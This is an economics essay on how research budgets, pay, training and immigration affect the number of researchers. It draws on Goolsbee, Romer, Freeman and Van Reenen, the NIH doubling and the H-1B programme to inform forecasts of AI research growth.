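The figures for 1980 to 1984 allow a rough estimate of *e*. If federal research money had covered the whole salary bill for physicists, an 11 per cent increase that raised pay by 6.2 per cent would imply an elasticity of about 0.8. But other employers also paid physicists. If the federal share was 70 per cent and other employers' spending did not change, total spending on physicists rose by only 7.7 per cent, most of which went into pay, and the elasticity would be about 0.2. The same calculations for aeronautical engineers give 1.2 and 0.5. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed federal share, but they are in line with Freeman's finding that supply responds weakly in the short run.

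Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they treat all additional spending as additional research. On those figures, the true effect is between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the conventional estimate. Forbes ASAP made a stronger claim, that the finding showed most of the money went to higher salaries. If that were true of research spending in general, the conventional estimates would be more than 100 per cent too high. It may be true of physicists in the early 1980s, but Goolsbee's overall conclusion still leaves most of the estimated effect.

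He also found that employers who get no federal money have to match the higher salaries, so they can afford less research. If the government hires 1,000 additional engineers and private companies lose 600 as a result, the country has only 400 more people doing research. Counting only the staff of government projects would therefore exaggerate the effect.

### How much of this survives in the long run

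Goolsbee accepted that higher pay could eventually bring more people into science, though Forbes ASAP reports that he thought it a roundabout way of doing so. It may be roundabout as a policy, but for a forecast of AI over several decades, it matters only that the additional people eventually arrive. Bound and Morales (2016), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, summarise the classic research as finding that supply is likely to be inelastic in the short run and quite elastic over a longer period. Goolsbee's data are most informative about the years soon after a change in spending, when few students who responded to it could have graduated.

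Movement between fields also makes the supply of researchers more elastic, since a physicist can learn machine learning much faster than a school-leaver can become a physicist. Most such movement only shifts researchers from one part of science to another. The losses matter to Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 argument to the extent that AI needs the fields that lose people. Losing a chip designer might slow AI progress, for example, while losing a particle physicist may have no effect on it.

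Visas also let American employers change the number of engineers within about a year, according to a National Academies appendix. But this too mostly moves existing engineers rather than adding to the world's total.

Syverson also lists smaller sources of supply: graduates who would have taken other jobs, engineers who postpone retirement, and technicians who take on more advanced work. Employers doubt the quality of some of these people. *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* also notes that firms may accept weaker candidates during a shortage, in which case the number of researchers overstates the gain. But higher pay might keep very able people in research who would otherwise go into finance. Goolsbee's argument treats a pay rise as money lost to research, so it overstates the loss if better pay attracts better researchers.

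The evidence suggests that treating the supply of researchers as fixed is reasonable over a year or two, but not over twenty. After a sudden increase in research money, the elasticity of headcount with respect to spending seems likely to be well below 0.5 at first. Over a couple of decades, 0.5 to 0.8 seems more plausible, provided the money keeps coming and universities have room for the students. The doubling of the American medical research budget, which started in 1998, is a test of what happens when the money stops growing.

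### Romer's case for paying for training

Universities may not have room for the students, which worried Romer more than students' indifference to pay. He argued that American governments had spent two decades subsidising demand for scientists, through tax credits and research grants to companies, without asking where the scientists would come from. Raising research spending by 1 per cent of national income, then about $100 billion a year, would require roughly 500,000 more research workers at $200,000 each for salary and equipment.

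Romer thought that undergraduate education was the main bottleneck. Among white American students, 12 per cent started college intending to study natural sciences and 9 per cent engineering, but only 8 per cent graduated in natural sciences and 5 per cent in engineering. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in the mathematics courses he examined got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in comparable English courses. Romer attributed these figures to universities having a fixed number of professors in each subject, which gives them little reason to let popular science departments grow, and to strict grading, which keeps student numbers down. The figures would look the same if students found science harder than they expected.

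He proposed paying for supply directly:

- Universities would receive about $1 billion a year for producing more science and engineering graduates. With a target of 100,000 additional degrees a year, this comes to $10,000 per degree.
- National examinations would measure what the graduates had learned, so that universities could not earn the money by lowering standards or relabelling degrees.
- Promising school-leavers would get fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, at any institution, on condition that they first completed a degree in science or engineering. This would cost another $1 billion a year.

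Romer wanted to award the fellowships at random among qualified students. Comparing the winners with the others would show how many people the money had brought into science. Nobody knows this number for most research subsidies.

The equations used earlier also show when training is the better use of money. Suppose a training programme raises the number of people willing to do research at any given salary by 10 per cent, while total spending on researchers stays the same. Pay then falls, and some people leave for other work. The number of researchers rises by 10/(1 + *e*) per cent. If *e* is 0.5, that is 6.7 per cent, twice the effect of a 10 per cent rise in research spending. If *e* is 3, it is 2.5 per cent, a third of the effect of that spending rise. Romer's case is strongest where supply responds least to pay. If training and spending both rise by 10 per cent, the number of researchers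 rises by 10 per cent whatever the value of *e*, and pay stays the same.

Timing is a problem for Romer's proposal, because new training places also take years to produce researchers, and by then students have had time to respond to higher pay by themselves. The long-run value of *e* is therefore the one that matters for his proposal, and Freeman thinks it is high, as do Ryoo and Rosen. Ryoo and Rosen conclude that subsidies to build up technical talent ahead of demand are misplaced unless the government can predict the market better than the people in it.

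Romer doubted that students could respond well, because they lacked information. His research assistant applied to 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering, and none supplied figures on graduates' salaries. Seven of ten business schools included them in their first packet. But Freeman cites surveys of several thousand college students who knew how fields ranked by salary and which salaries had recently changed. Students can evidently learn about pay even when departments don't supply the figures, though probably not much about their chances of a permanent job in research.

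Romer's other evidence is mixed. The number of American engineering graduates rose after 1981 but was back at its 1981 level in 1995. The lack of overall growth suggests that supply hardly responded to the computer boom, but Freeman's model would predict this kind of rise and fall. Master's degrees in engineering grew by about 70 per cent over the same period. Romer suggests that departments expanded these courses because they could keep part of the fees. If so, students were willing to enrol when universities offered more places.

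Doctorates in science and engineering increased from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995. Romer attributes this to government support for university research, which pays for doctoral students as assistants. So research money did produce more trained people, contrary to the simple version of his argument. It did less to create careers for them. The number of people with recent doctorates working in academic institutions rose from 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, but the number in faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500. Foreign students accounted for most of the growth in doctorates, which fits Romer's view that American undergraduate education was the bottleneck.

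### What the pay of AI researchers shows

In 2025, the press reported that some companies had offered individual AI researchers $100 million or more, spread over several years. Such offers suggest that the companies could not quickly find anyone else they considered as good. They are consistent with an inelastic short-run supply of leading researchers, but we can infer little from them about the supply of AI researchers in general.

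An elasticity compares a change in pay with a change in the number of researchers, and a few enormous offers don't show either change for the field as a whole. They can also distort average pay. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers who earn $200,000 each, or $20 billion in total. If companies raise the pay of 50 of them to about $25 million a year, the total rises by more than 6 per cent without adding any researchers. At the old salary, that increase would have paid for about 6,200 more researchers.

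The size of the offers also reflects demand. A company that expects one person's ideas to save it a billion dollars in computing power might pay that person $100 million even if ordinary researchers were easy to find. Young technology companies give much of their pay in shares, so the value of that pay can rise with the stock market while the supply of researchers stays the same.

For a single company, the supply of researchers may be quite elastic, because high pay attracts people from universities and rivals. This helps to explain how the leading AI companies could grow so much faster than the field. Estimating *e* for the whole field requires data on ordinary researchers' pay as well as their number. If their pay rose by 20 per cent in a year when their number rose by 10 per cent, the short-run elasticity would be about 0.5. That estimate would be too high if some of the newcomers had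 come for other reasons, such as excitement about the technology.

Applications to North American computing doctorates have risen, which suggests that students have noticed the opportunities, but the number who started one fell in 2025. If the cause was a lack of funded places, higher salaries at companies can't fix that, and may make it worse by drawing away the professors who would supervise the students. In that case, funding doctoral places, as Romer recommended, would add more researchers than raising pay again. But a student who started in the autumn of 2026 would probably not finish until after 2030.

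## What happened when research budgets rose suddenly

The slow supply of researchers matters most when a government raises its research budget faster than universities can train people. The United States did this after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and again for medical research between 1998 and 2003. In the 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each started a large AI programme. In all these cases, laboratories got the new money before universities could supply new researchers, and many who trained during the boom were looking for jobs after it ended.

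### After Sputnik

Federal spending on research and development roughly doubled between 1956 and 1962, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. The increase began before Sputnik was launched in October 1957, but the satellite gave Congress a reason to raise spending much further. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, science teaching and graduate fellowships.

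The Act provided 1,000 fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, each for up to three years of graduate study. The programme was substantial, since American universities awarded just under 9,000 doctorates in 1958, although humanities students could apply too. It resembled the fellowships Romer proposed four decades later. Doctorates grew by an average of about 10 per cent a year, to more than 29,000 in 1970. The original 5,500 fellowships can account for only a small part of that growth. Research grants also paid for doctoral students, and the number of college graduates who could go on to a doctorate was rising anyway.

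Freeman and Van Reenen note that the boom also raised scientists' salaries greatly, because the supply of scientists was then mostly domestic, and that the higher salaries later brought more American students into science. But someone who started college in the autumn after Sputnik would have finished a first degree in 1962 and a doctorate around 1967, when the boom was nearly over. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) attributes much of the decline in federal research funding since the late 1960s to cuts at NASA and the Department of Defense, after the moon landing and the deployment of nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines. Physics had depended heavily on this money, and the number of new American doctorates in the field fell by more than a third during the 1970s.

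The Sputnik boom added many researchers, but this took a decade or more, and students kept arriving after demand had weakened. It is hard to say how many of them would have become researchers without the boom.

### The AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would reason with logical rules and carry out many operations at once. The United States and Britain responded in 1983. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, set up the Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots. Britain's Alvey programme covered chips and software as well as AI. It cost about £350 million over five years, with the government paying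 more than half and companies the rest.

These programmes could start quickly because they mostly used people who were already trained. The Fifth Generation project's institute in Tokyo opened with about 40 researchers, nearly all on loan from electronics companies and government laboratories. The loans moved people into one kind of AI research without increasing the total number of computer researchers in Japan. Alvey paid for joint projects between companies and universities that already had computing staff.

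The American programme, Strategic Computing, spent an average of $100 million a year. If a researcher cost $150,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, this budget would have supported about 670 researchers at a time. The number of additional AI researchers must have been smaller, because the money also supported people already in the field and paid for a lot of hardware.

None of the programmes lasted long compared with a research career. A British student who started a doctorate in 1984 because of Alvey would have finished in 1987 or 1988, just as the programme was ending, and the government did not replace it with anything of the same size. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, around the time the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Japan ended the main Fifth Generation project in 1992. Many of the people involved presumably moved into other kinds of computing,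 which is easier than leaving research altogether, so AI research may later have regained some of their skills.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found a similar pattern for American defence research in general. When Congress gave the military more money for research, companies built up their own research, by as much as 85 cents for each additional dollar of defence research capital after about five years. The effect later reversed. This is only indirect evidence about Strategic Computing, since most defence research money goes to developing weapons. But a programme of military contracts could well have expanded company research for a few years without leaving it permanently larger.

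### Doubling the medical research budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biological research. In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, an increase of about 7 per cent a year. The Clinton administration chose to double it in five years, which required about 15 per cent a year, and the Bush administration completed the increase in 2003.

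The budget grew much faster than the number of researchers. The table combines several of Freeman and Van Reenen's figures.

| NIH and American biology, 1998 to 2003 | Growth |
|---|---|
| NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion | 93% |
| The same, adjusted for consumer prices | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for the prices of biomedical research | 66% |
| Number of NIH research grants | 37% |
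| Postdocs in the biological sciences | 18% |
| Scientists who won an R01 or equivalent grant that year | 17% |
| Senior faculty in the life sciences | 13% |

An R01 is the NIH's standard grant for a principal investigator, a scientist who runs a laboratory. It pays for the research of a whole team, including postdocs and doctoral students.

If the budget rose by 76 per cent and the number of postdocs by 18 per cent, the spending elasticity of headcount was about 0.29, because 1.76 to the power 0.29 is 1.18. For senior faculty it was about 0.22. Adjusting the budget for biomedical prices instead of consumer prices raises these figures to 0.33 and 0.24. All four are well below 0.5, roughly as one would expect in the first few years if researchers are slow to train.

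These ratios only roughly estimate the effect of the money. The number of postdocs had been growing quickly since the early 1980s, so some of the 18 per cent increase would have happened without the doubling. But the table leaves out doctoral students and technicians, and the NIH is not the only employer or funder of biologists. If other funders raised their spending more slowly, total spending on biology grew by less than 76 per cent, and the true elasticity was higher. A graph in Freeman and Van Reenen also shows the number of principal investigators barely rising during the doubling, so senior positions may have grown even less than the faculty figures suggest.

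Much of the money went into larger grants. The average research grant rose 38 per cent, from about $291,000 in 1998 to $401,000 in 2003, while consumer prices rose by about 13 per cent. A larger grant can pay for more staff, better equipment or higher salaries. The inelastic supply of researchers that Goolsbee described could explain part of why funding grew faster than the number of researchers, though the grant figures don't show how much.

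Foreign-born scientists made up much of the increase in postdocs, and about half of them had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Unlike in the Sputnik years, American laboratories did not have to wait for American students to finish their training, so Freeman and Van Reenen expected a modern increase in research spending to have more effect on the number of researchers and less on their pay. The worldwide gain is smaller, because some of these scientists would have done research at home anyway.

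### Why the speed of an increase matters

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a short surge by using a formula economists normally apply to machinery:

*K*(this year) = *I*(this year) + (1 − *δ*) × *K*(last year).

Here *K* is the number of working scientists, *I* is the number who start during the year, and *δ* is the proportion who leave. Because new scientists add to an existing workforce, a small percentage change in *K* can require a large percentage change in *I*.

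Suppose a country has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay level. If the government wants 1,200 within a year, the country needs 250 new scientists that year, 50 to replace those who leave and 200 to grow. After that, it needs only 60 a year to stay at 1,200. If it instead grows by 20 scientists a year for ten years, the number of newcomers it needs rises from 70 in the first year to 79 in the tenth, then falls to 60.

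| Year | Scientists, fast increase | Newcomers needed | Scientists, gradual increase | Newcomers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 250 | 1,020 | 70 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,100 | 74 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,200 | 79 |
| 11 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,200 | 60 |

Both routes end with the same number of scientists, but the fast one needs five times the usual number of newcomers for a single year. Universities can't train them that quickly. If they expand their doctoral programmes in response, the extra graduates arrive some years later, when laboratories need only 60 newcomers a year. The expansion can therefore leave a surplus of scientists even though the government never cuts the number it employs.

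Laboratories can also take trained people from other work. Freeman and Van Reenen allow for this by multiplying the number of trained scientists by the proportion who do basic research in universities. If a country has 2,000 trained scientists and half of them work in university research, raising the proportion to 60 per cent immediately increases the number of university researchers from 1,000 to 1,200, but leaves companies, government and teaching with 800 scientists instead of 1,000.

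A laboratory that grows quickly also has to find space for its new staff, buy equipment and have experienced researchers train them. Freeman and Van Reenen call these adjustment costs and assume that they rise more than in proportion to the size of the expansion, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. A common version of this assumption makes the cost proportional to the square of the yearly change. Adding 200 scientists in one year then costs 200², or 40,000 units. Adding 20 a year for ten years costs ten times 20², or 4,000 units, a tenth as much.

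Freeman and Van Reenen assumed the squared cost rather than measuring it at the NIH, though they cite several studies that found high adjustment costs for research. They also acknowledge that a sudden jump is better if most of the cost of expansion is fixed, like the cost of closing a building once for repairs. They think this is unlikely for a whole research system.

The model also gives little weight to getting results early. In the example, the fast increase provides 12,000 years of scientists' work over the first decade and the gradual one provides 11,100. The government has to pay for the additional 900 years, but even a wasteful surge could bring a discovery forward, which matters to someone who wants to know when AI will reach a certain level. Freeman and Van Reenen were instead asking how to get the most research for the money.

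### When the budget stopped growing

The NIH budget rose by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, then barely changed for two years. Because prices kept rising, its real value in 2007 was 6.6 per cent below the 2004 level. The fall was 10.9 per cent when measured against the prices of biomedical research.

The stock-and-flow formula shows why this was so hard on newcomers. Growth of 13 per cent in five years is about 2.5 per cent a year. If 5 per cent of senior faculty leave each year, universities growing at that rate hire about 7.5 people a year for every 100 in post. When growth stops, they hire only 5, so a third of the openings disappear even though nobody has lost a job. If the faculty then shrinks in line with a real-terms budget cut of 6.6 per cent over three years, they hire fewer than 3. These figures are illustrative, but Freeman and Van Reenen report that growth in both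 senior faculty and postdocs effectively stopped after the doubling. In the NIH's own laboratories, the number of principal investigators fell by 9 per cent.

Meanwhile, people who had trained during the boom were starting to apply for their own grants. Applications from scientists who had never held an NIH grant rose from 8,377 in 2003 to 9,399 in 2006, while awards to them fell from 1,720 to 1,384. Their success rate fell from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent, and the rate for scientists with previous NIH funding fell from 35.1 to 23.6 per cent.

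The cuts had another, less obvious effect on research. Scientists wrote more proposals just as each proposal became less likely to succeed. For new projects, the average number of submissions per award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist needs one grant and can submit no proposal, one or two. A second proposal helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds. With a chance *p* of success for each proposal, a second one is therefore worth writing if

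*p* × (1 − *p*) × value of the grant > cost of writing a proposal.

Suppose a grant is worth ten times the cost of a proposal, and a second proposal helps only if the first fails. A leading scientist with a 90 per cent chance of success gains an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.9 times the cost, from a second proposal, so it isn't worth writing. If cuts reduce the chance to 70 per cent, the gain rises to 2.1 times the cost and the scientist writes two. The second proposal stops being worthwhile only when the chance falls to about 11 per cent. At 10 per cent, even the first isn't worth writing.

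In the short run, then, a budget cut can reduce research by more than it reduces the number of researchers, because those who remain spend more time applying for funding. They also have less time to review one another's proposals. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by Freeman and Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, predicts that this will not last, because scientists who repeatedly fail to win grants will eventually leave research, and students who see this will choose other careers.

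The same thing can happen without a cut, as it did at the National Science Foundation, which funds research in most other sciences. The foundation made its grants larger so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. Between 1997 and 2006 the average grant grew by 72 per cent and the number of grants by only 13 per cent. The larger grants attracted more competition, which largely defeated the purpose. Applications rose much faster than grants, the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent, and the average number of proposals that successful scientists submitted to get a grant rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

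Some of the young biologists' difficulties began before the doubling. The life sciences had about one postdoc for every two tenured faculty members in 1987 and about three for every four in 1999, when the doubling had barely started. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s to find posts in academic research. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 had also been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. The NIH could have used the doubling to help young scientists become independent sooner, but it spent most of the money in other ways.

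Most postdocs who failed to become professors were likely to end up in research jobs outside universities, for instance at drug companies. A headcount of academic scientists would not include them. The bust could therefore have hurt scientists badly while the loss to medical research was fairly small, particularly if companies were short of people with the same skills.

Freeman and Van Reenen would have preferred Congress to choose a level of research spending as a share of national income and move towards it gradually. They also suggest that universities keep part of each grant in reserve to support laboratories when funding is scarce. They would favour a younger scientist over an equally good older one, because scientists also learn from the work a grant funds, and one with 30 years left to work can use that knowledge for longer than one with five. They concede that this argument is weaker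 in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. An older scientist may also pass on more to students.

### How much more science the money bought

Scientific output does not appear to have risen as much as the NIH budget. The number of biomedical papers published by American laboratories kept growing after 1999, but at about the same steady rate as before. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers did not grow between 1995 and 2005, although their share of basic research funding did.

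Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally good, so any later difference was probably due to the grant. The winners published only slightly more, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This is better evidence of cause than national totals, but it probably understates a grant's effect, because some of the losers will have found money elsewhere and the ideas behind a losing proposal can still produce papers. It is also weak evidence about the strongest applicants, who were never close to the borderline.

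The results don't prove that the doubling failed. Nobody knows how many papers American biologists would have published without it, and a simple count treats a major discovery and a minor one alike. The count also ends in 2005, too early to show the results of many careers and projects that the money started. Freeman and Van Reenen say the figures are consistent with the NIH having got less from a rapid increase than it would have from a gradual one.

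Later assessments have not been much more favorable. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects "mixed, at best". Because budgets are annual, institutions were under pressure to spend the money quickly, and they hired many young researchers on salaries that depended on continued grants. Sampat suspects that the competition afterwards harmed innovative research, but says this is his instinct and that it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

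### Large returns after a long delay

Fieldhouse and Mertens are much more positive about government research as a whole. In the December 2025 revision of *The Returns to Government R&D*, they estimate that American government research outside defence has returned 140 to 210 per cent a year since the Second World War. An earlier version estimated 150 to 300 per cent. For comparison, they cite estimates of about 55 per cent for private research and 12 per cent for public infrastructure.

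The same events can affect both research budgets and later economic growth, so comparing the two would not be enough to show this. For example, a recession might lead Congress to spend more on research while also harming productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore identified 257 sizeable changes in the research budgets of the main federal agencies from 1947 to 2019, and used official documents, speeches and newspaper reports to find out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 changes made in response to recessions, inflation, energy crises and similar short-term problems, then followed the economy for fifteen years after the remaining changes, which mostly had longer-term aims such as reaching the moon or curing cancer.

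They measure government research as a stock of capital, which is the accumulated value of past research spending minus about 16 per cent a year for obsolescence. The next table shows what followed an increase in non-defence budgets that eventually raised this stock by 1 per cent.

| Outcome | Largest increase | When the increase was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 0.5% | 3 to 8 years later |
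| Index of valuable patents | 2% | 7 to 13 years later |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | over 1% | from about 8 years later, with a peak at 10 |
| Productivity of businesses | 0.2% | 8 to 15 years later |

Productivity here means the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. The order of events makes sense. Researchers start work, companies patent inventions, and productivity rises as businesses use them. New doctorates come late because the training is long.

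The 0.5 per cent figure for researchers can't be compared directly with the 0.2 to 0.3 from the NIH doubling. It covers all American researchers, including those in companies, and it relates their number to the stock of past research, not to a single year's spending. Raising that stock by 1 per cent within a few years takes a much larger percentage increase in the yearly budget.

Some of the gain in productivity comes from roads, schools and other public works that also expanded after the budget increases. After allowing for these, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1 per cent more government research capital raises output by about 0.11 per cent. Government research capital is worth about 6 per cent of national income, so in an economy with an income of $100 billion, 1 per cent more of it costs $60 million and raises yearly output by $110 million. That is a return of about 180 per cent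 a year, before subtracting the 16 per cent a year needed to replace research that becomes obsolete.

Fieldhouse and Mertens get similar returns when they leave out NASA, whose budget changed most sharply, but the results become much less precise. If they leave out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the effect is only marginally significant, so the evidence for high returns depends heavily on the years around Sputnik. They find no reliable long-run benefit to business productivity from defence research, though secrecy may delay any benefit beyond fifteen years.

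*Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) used a different method and also found large benefits. Dyèvre matched 3.1 million patents to almost 10,000 companies listed on North American stock exchanges. He compared companies that worked on the same technologies as a growing government agency with those that worked on others. Publicly funded research raised other companies' productivity two to three times as much as privately funded research did. His model suggests that the decline in public research could explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they are not completely independent because part of Dyèvre's evidence comes from the same wars and space race.

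### How a wasteful surge can still pay

These high returns are compatible with the disappointing results of the NIH doubling, partly because the studies covered different periods. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear rise in productivity until eight years after a budget increase. For money that Congress approved between 1998 and 2003, the rise would come somewhere between 2006 and 2018, but Freeman and Van Reenen had publication figures only up to about 2005.

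The two studies also made different comparisons: Freeman and Van Reenen compared a sudden increase with a gradual one, while Fieldhouse and Mertens compared an increase with no increase. If better timing would have raised a return of 171 per cent, which is near the middle of Fieldhouse and Mertens's range, to 250 per cent, the sudden increase wasted almost a third of the potential return but was still an excellent investment. The 250 per cent figure is invented, but Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates already include waste of this kind because they cover many booms and busts. In their data, spending on non-defence research typically builds up for about six years after a budget increase and then falls, dropping below its original path after ten to twelve years.

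The number of papers is also a poor guide to economic value, since one useful drug or material can matter more than thousands of articles. The NIH doubling may really have had below-average returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an average for the whole postwar period, in which NASA accounts for more of the money than the NIH, and they warn that future returns may differ.

In their results, the number of researchers rose for several years, returned to its previous level, and was below that level by the end of the fifteen years, probably because the increase in spending had reversed. Productivity stayed higher because businesses could keep using the researchers' discoveries. A temporary surge in AI funding could similarly produce lasting ideas without a lasting increase in the number of people working on AI. A forecaster who expects that number to keep growing has to assume that the budget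 will keep growing too, or that researchers who lose their grants will find other employers.

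## How growth of the information technology industry produces AI researchers

The second route in Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter is the growth of the information technology (IT) industry. Cheaper hardware makes new products profitable, so the industry grows and needs more programmers. Companies offer more jobs and better pay to attract them, which leads more students to choose computer science. A few years later, some of those students go into AI research instead of industry.

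In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg estimated that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so each doubling of hardware accompanied a rise of roughly 10 per cent in the number of people, an elasticity of about 0.14. These are very round numbers, and the calculation attributes all the growth in people to hardware, though bigger universities and a richer world would have produced some of it anyway. Still, twentyfold growth in 40 years is nearly 8 per cent a year, which is fast for any profession.

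### The internet boom

The boom of the late 1990s is a good test of the steps by which industry growth leads to more students. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) uses US census figures for people with at least a bachelor's degree. The number working as computer scientists or software developers rose by 161 per cent between 1990 and 2000, compared with 14 per cent for other scientific and engineering jobs. Computer scientists' median pay rose by 18 per cent after inflation.

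Cheaper hardware was one cause of the boom, along with the web browser, search engines, the Java programming language and free server software. The census can't show how many of these jobs would have appeared if computers had stayed at their 1990 prices. Presumably there would have been far fewer, since the web depended on millions of people being able to afford a computer.

*Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2018) gives yearly figures for the boom. The table scales them so that the whole American workforce of 1994 is 10,000 people. Anyone who moved to the United States after age 18 counts as foreign.

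| Year | American computer scientists | Foreign computer scientists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| 1995 | 102 | 16 | 118 |
| 1996 | 112 | 19 | 131 |
| 1997 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 1998 | 127 | 26 | 153 |
| 1999 | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| 2000 | 135 | 37 | 172 |
| 2001 | 137 | 40 | 177 |

Computer science graduates alone could not have supplied this growth. About 120 million people worked in the United States in 1994, so the increase of 28 per 10,000 workers by 1998 amounted to roughly 340,000 people. Over those four years, American universities awarded only about 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science. Most of the newcomers must have switched from other jobs or taken degrees in other subjects.

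Because people can switch into programming from other fields, the supply of programmers is more elastic than the supply of engineers in Ryoo and Rosen's model, where employers can hire only new engineering graduates. Bound and colleagues estimate that if computer scientists' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to other graduates' pay, the relative number of Americans in computing rises by 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. Spending 10 per cent more on programmers would therefore buy about 7 per cent more of them, by the earlier formula for dividing money between pay and headcount. Governments that spent more on physicists in the 1980s got a much smaller increase in headcount for their money. But some of the growth in programmers may reduce the number of researchers, as when a physicist becomes a web developer.

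### Students respond late

Students responded to the industry's growth, but slowly. The share of American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from about 2 per cent in 1995 to more than 4 per cent in 2002, according to Bound and colleagues. By federal counts, universities awarded about 25,000 of these degrees in 1995 and fewer than 30,000 in 1998. The number peaked at nearly 60,000 in 2004, four years after technology shares crashed, and had fallen to about 38,000 by 2009.

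In their 2015 model, Bound and colleagues assume that students choose their main subject at 20 and graduate at 22. The share who choose computer science is

1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = (0.81 × *A* − *t*) / *s*.

*A* is the advantage students expect from a career in computing over one in another field. The factor 0.81 discounts it because the career starts two years later. *t* is the average student's preference for other subjects, and *s* measures how much students' tastes differ. For the share to double from 2 to 4 per cent, *x* has to rise by about 0.7. A modest improvement in pay is enough for this if most students have similar tastes, because *s* is then small, but it takes a large one if tastes vary widely.

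The peak in 2004 suggests that the real delay was longer than two years. Students who graduated that year and chose their subject at 20 would have chosen it in 2002, well into the slump. The timing makes more sense if they chose it when they started college in 2000. Bound and colleagues also tried a four-year delay, which made little difference to their conclusions.

They also tested whether students saw the boom coming. If students had foreseen it, enrolment would have jumped almost immediately, but it climbed gradually. A model in which students expected current conditions to last, and were surprised by each new rise in demand, fit the data better. This gives some support to Freeman's account of engineers, in which students follow the current market into a later glut. Professional forecasters did no better. In 1997 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the two fastest-growing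 occupations of the decade to 2006 would be in computing.

Students may have overreacted to the bust, staying away from computer science even after jobs had partly recovered. When Bound and colleagues extended their 2018 model beyond the boom, it matched pay and employment well but predicted more computer science students after 2004 than there were.

### What foreign programmers added

American companies could hire from abroad instead of waiting for more American students to graduate. The H-1B visa, which Congress created in 1990, lets an employer hire a foreign graduate in a specialised occupation for up to six years. Congress limited new visas to 65,000 a year, and employers began to reach the limit in the mid-1990s. After lobbying by the industry, Congress raised the limit to 115,000 for 1999 and 195,000 for 2000 to 2003, then let it fall back to 65,000. Computing jobs accounted for 11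 per cent of visas under the predecessor scheme in 1989 and for almost two-thirds of H-1B visas in 1999.

According to the table, the number of foreign computer scientists tripled in seven years. Bound and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the growth in computer scientists during the boom to foreigners, but the table's yearly figures imply about 40 per cent between 1994 and 2001.

To find out what this did to Americans, they built models of the market, fitted them to what happened, and reran them with the number of foreign computer scientists held near its 1994 level. In the 2015 version, employers can find computer scientists in three places: among new graduates, among Americans in other jobs and abroad. Switching jobs gets harder with age, and recruiting abroad gets more expensive as a company does more of it. Without the additional foreigners, by 2004:

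- computer scientists' pay would have been 2.8 to 3.8 per cent higher
- 7.0 to 13.6 per cent more Americans would have worked in computing
- enrolment in computer science would have been 20 to 26 per cent higher
- the total number of computer scientists would have been 3.8 to 9.0 per cent lower.

So foreign recruits replaced some Americans but still raised the total. The 2018 version has a similar estimate for 2001. For every 100 foreign computer scientists who came, between 33 and 61 Americans worked in some other graduate job instead, for a net gain of 39 to 67 computer scientists. The number of Americans in computing still rose every year, though more slowly than it would have otherwise, so these Americans weren't necessarily dismissed.

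The size of the displacement depends on how many more computer scientists companies hire when pay falls, and the researchers had no good way to measure this. In 2015 they tried a range of plausible values, so their results are ranges. In 2018 they derived demand from a model of the whole economy, in which 1 per cent more computer scientists in the IT industry makes every firm in it about 0.23 per cent more productive. They admit that this figure is probably too high, because they attributed all of the industry's technical progress to computer scientists.

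Other economists have found little or no displacement. Kerr and Lincoln compared American cities that depended on H-1B workers to different degrees, and found that more visas went with more patents and did not reduce Americans' employment. Bound and colleagues think both results could be right. Companies go to the trouble of recruiting abroad mainly when they are expanding, so foreign and American employment rise together even if each slightly reduces the other.

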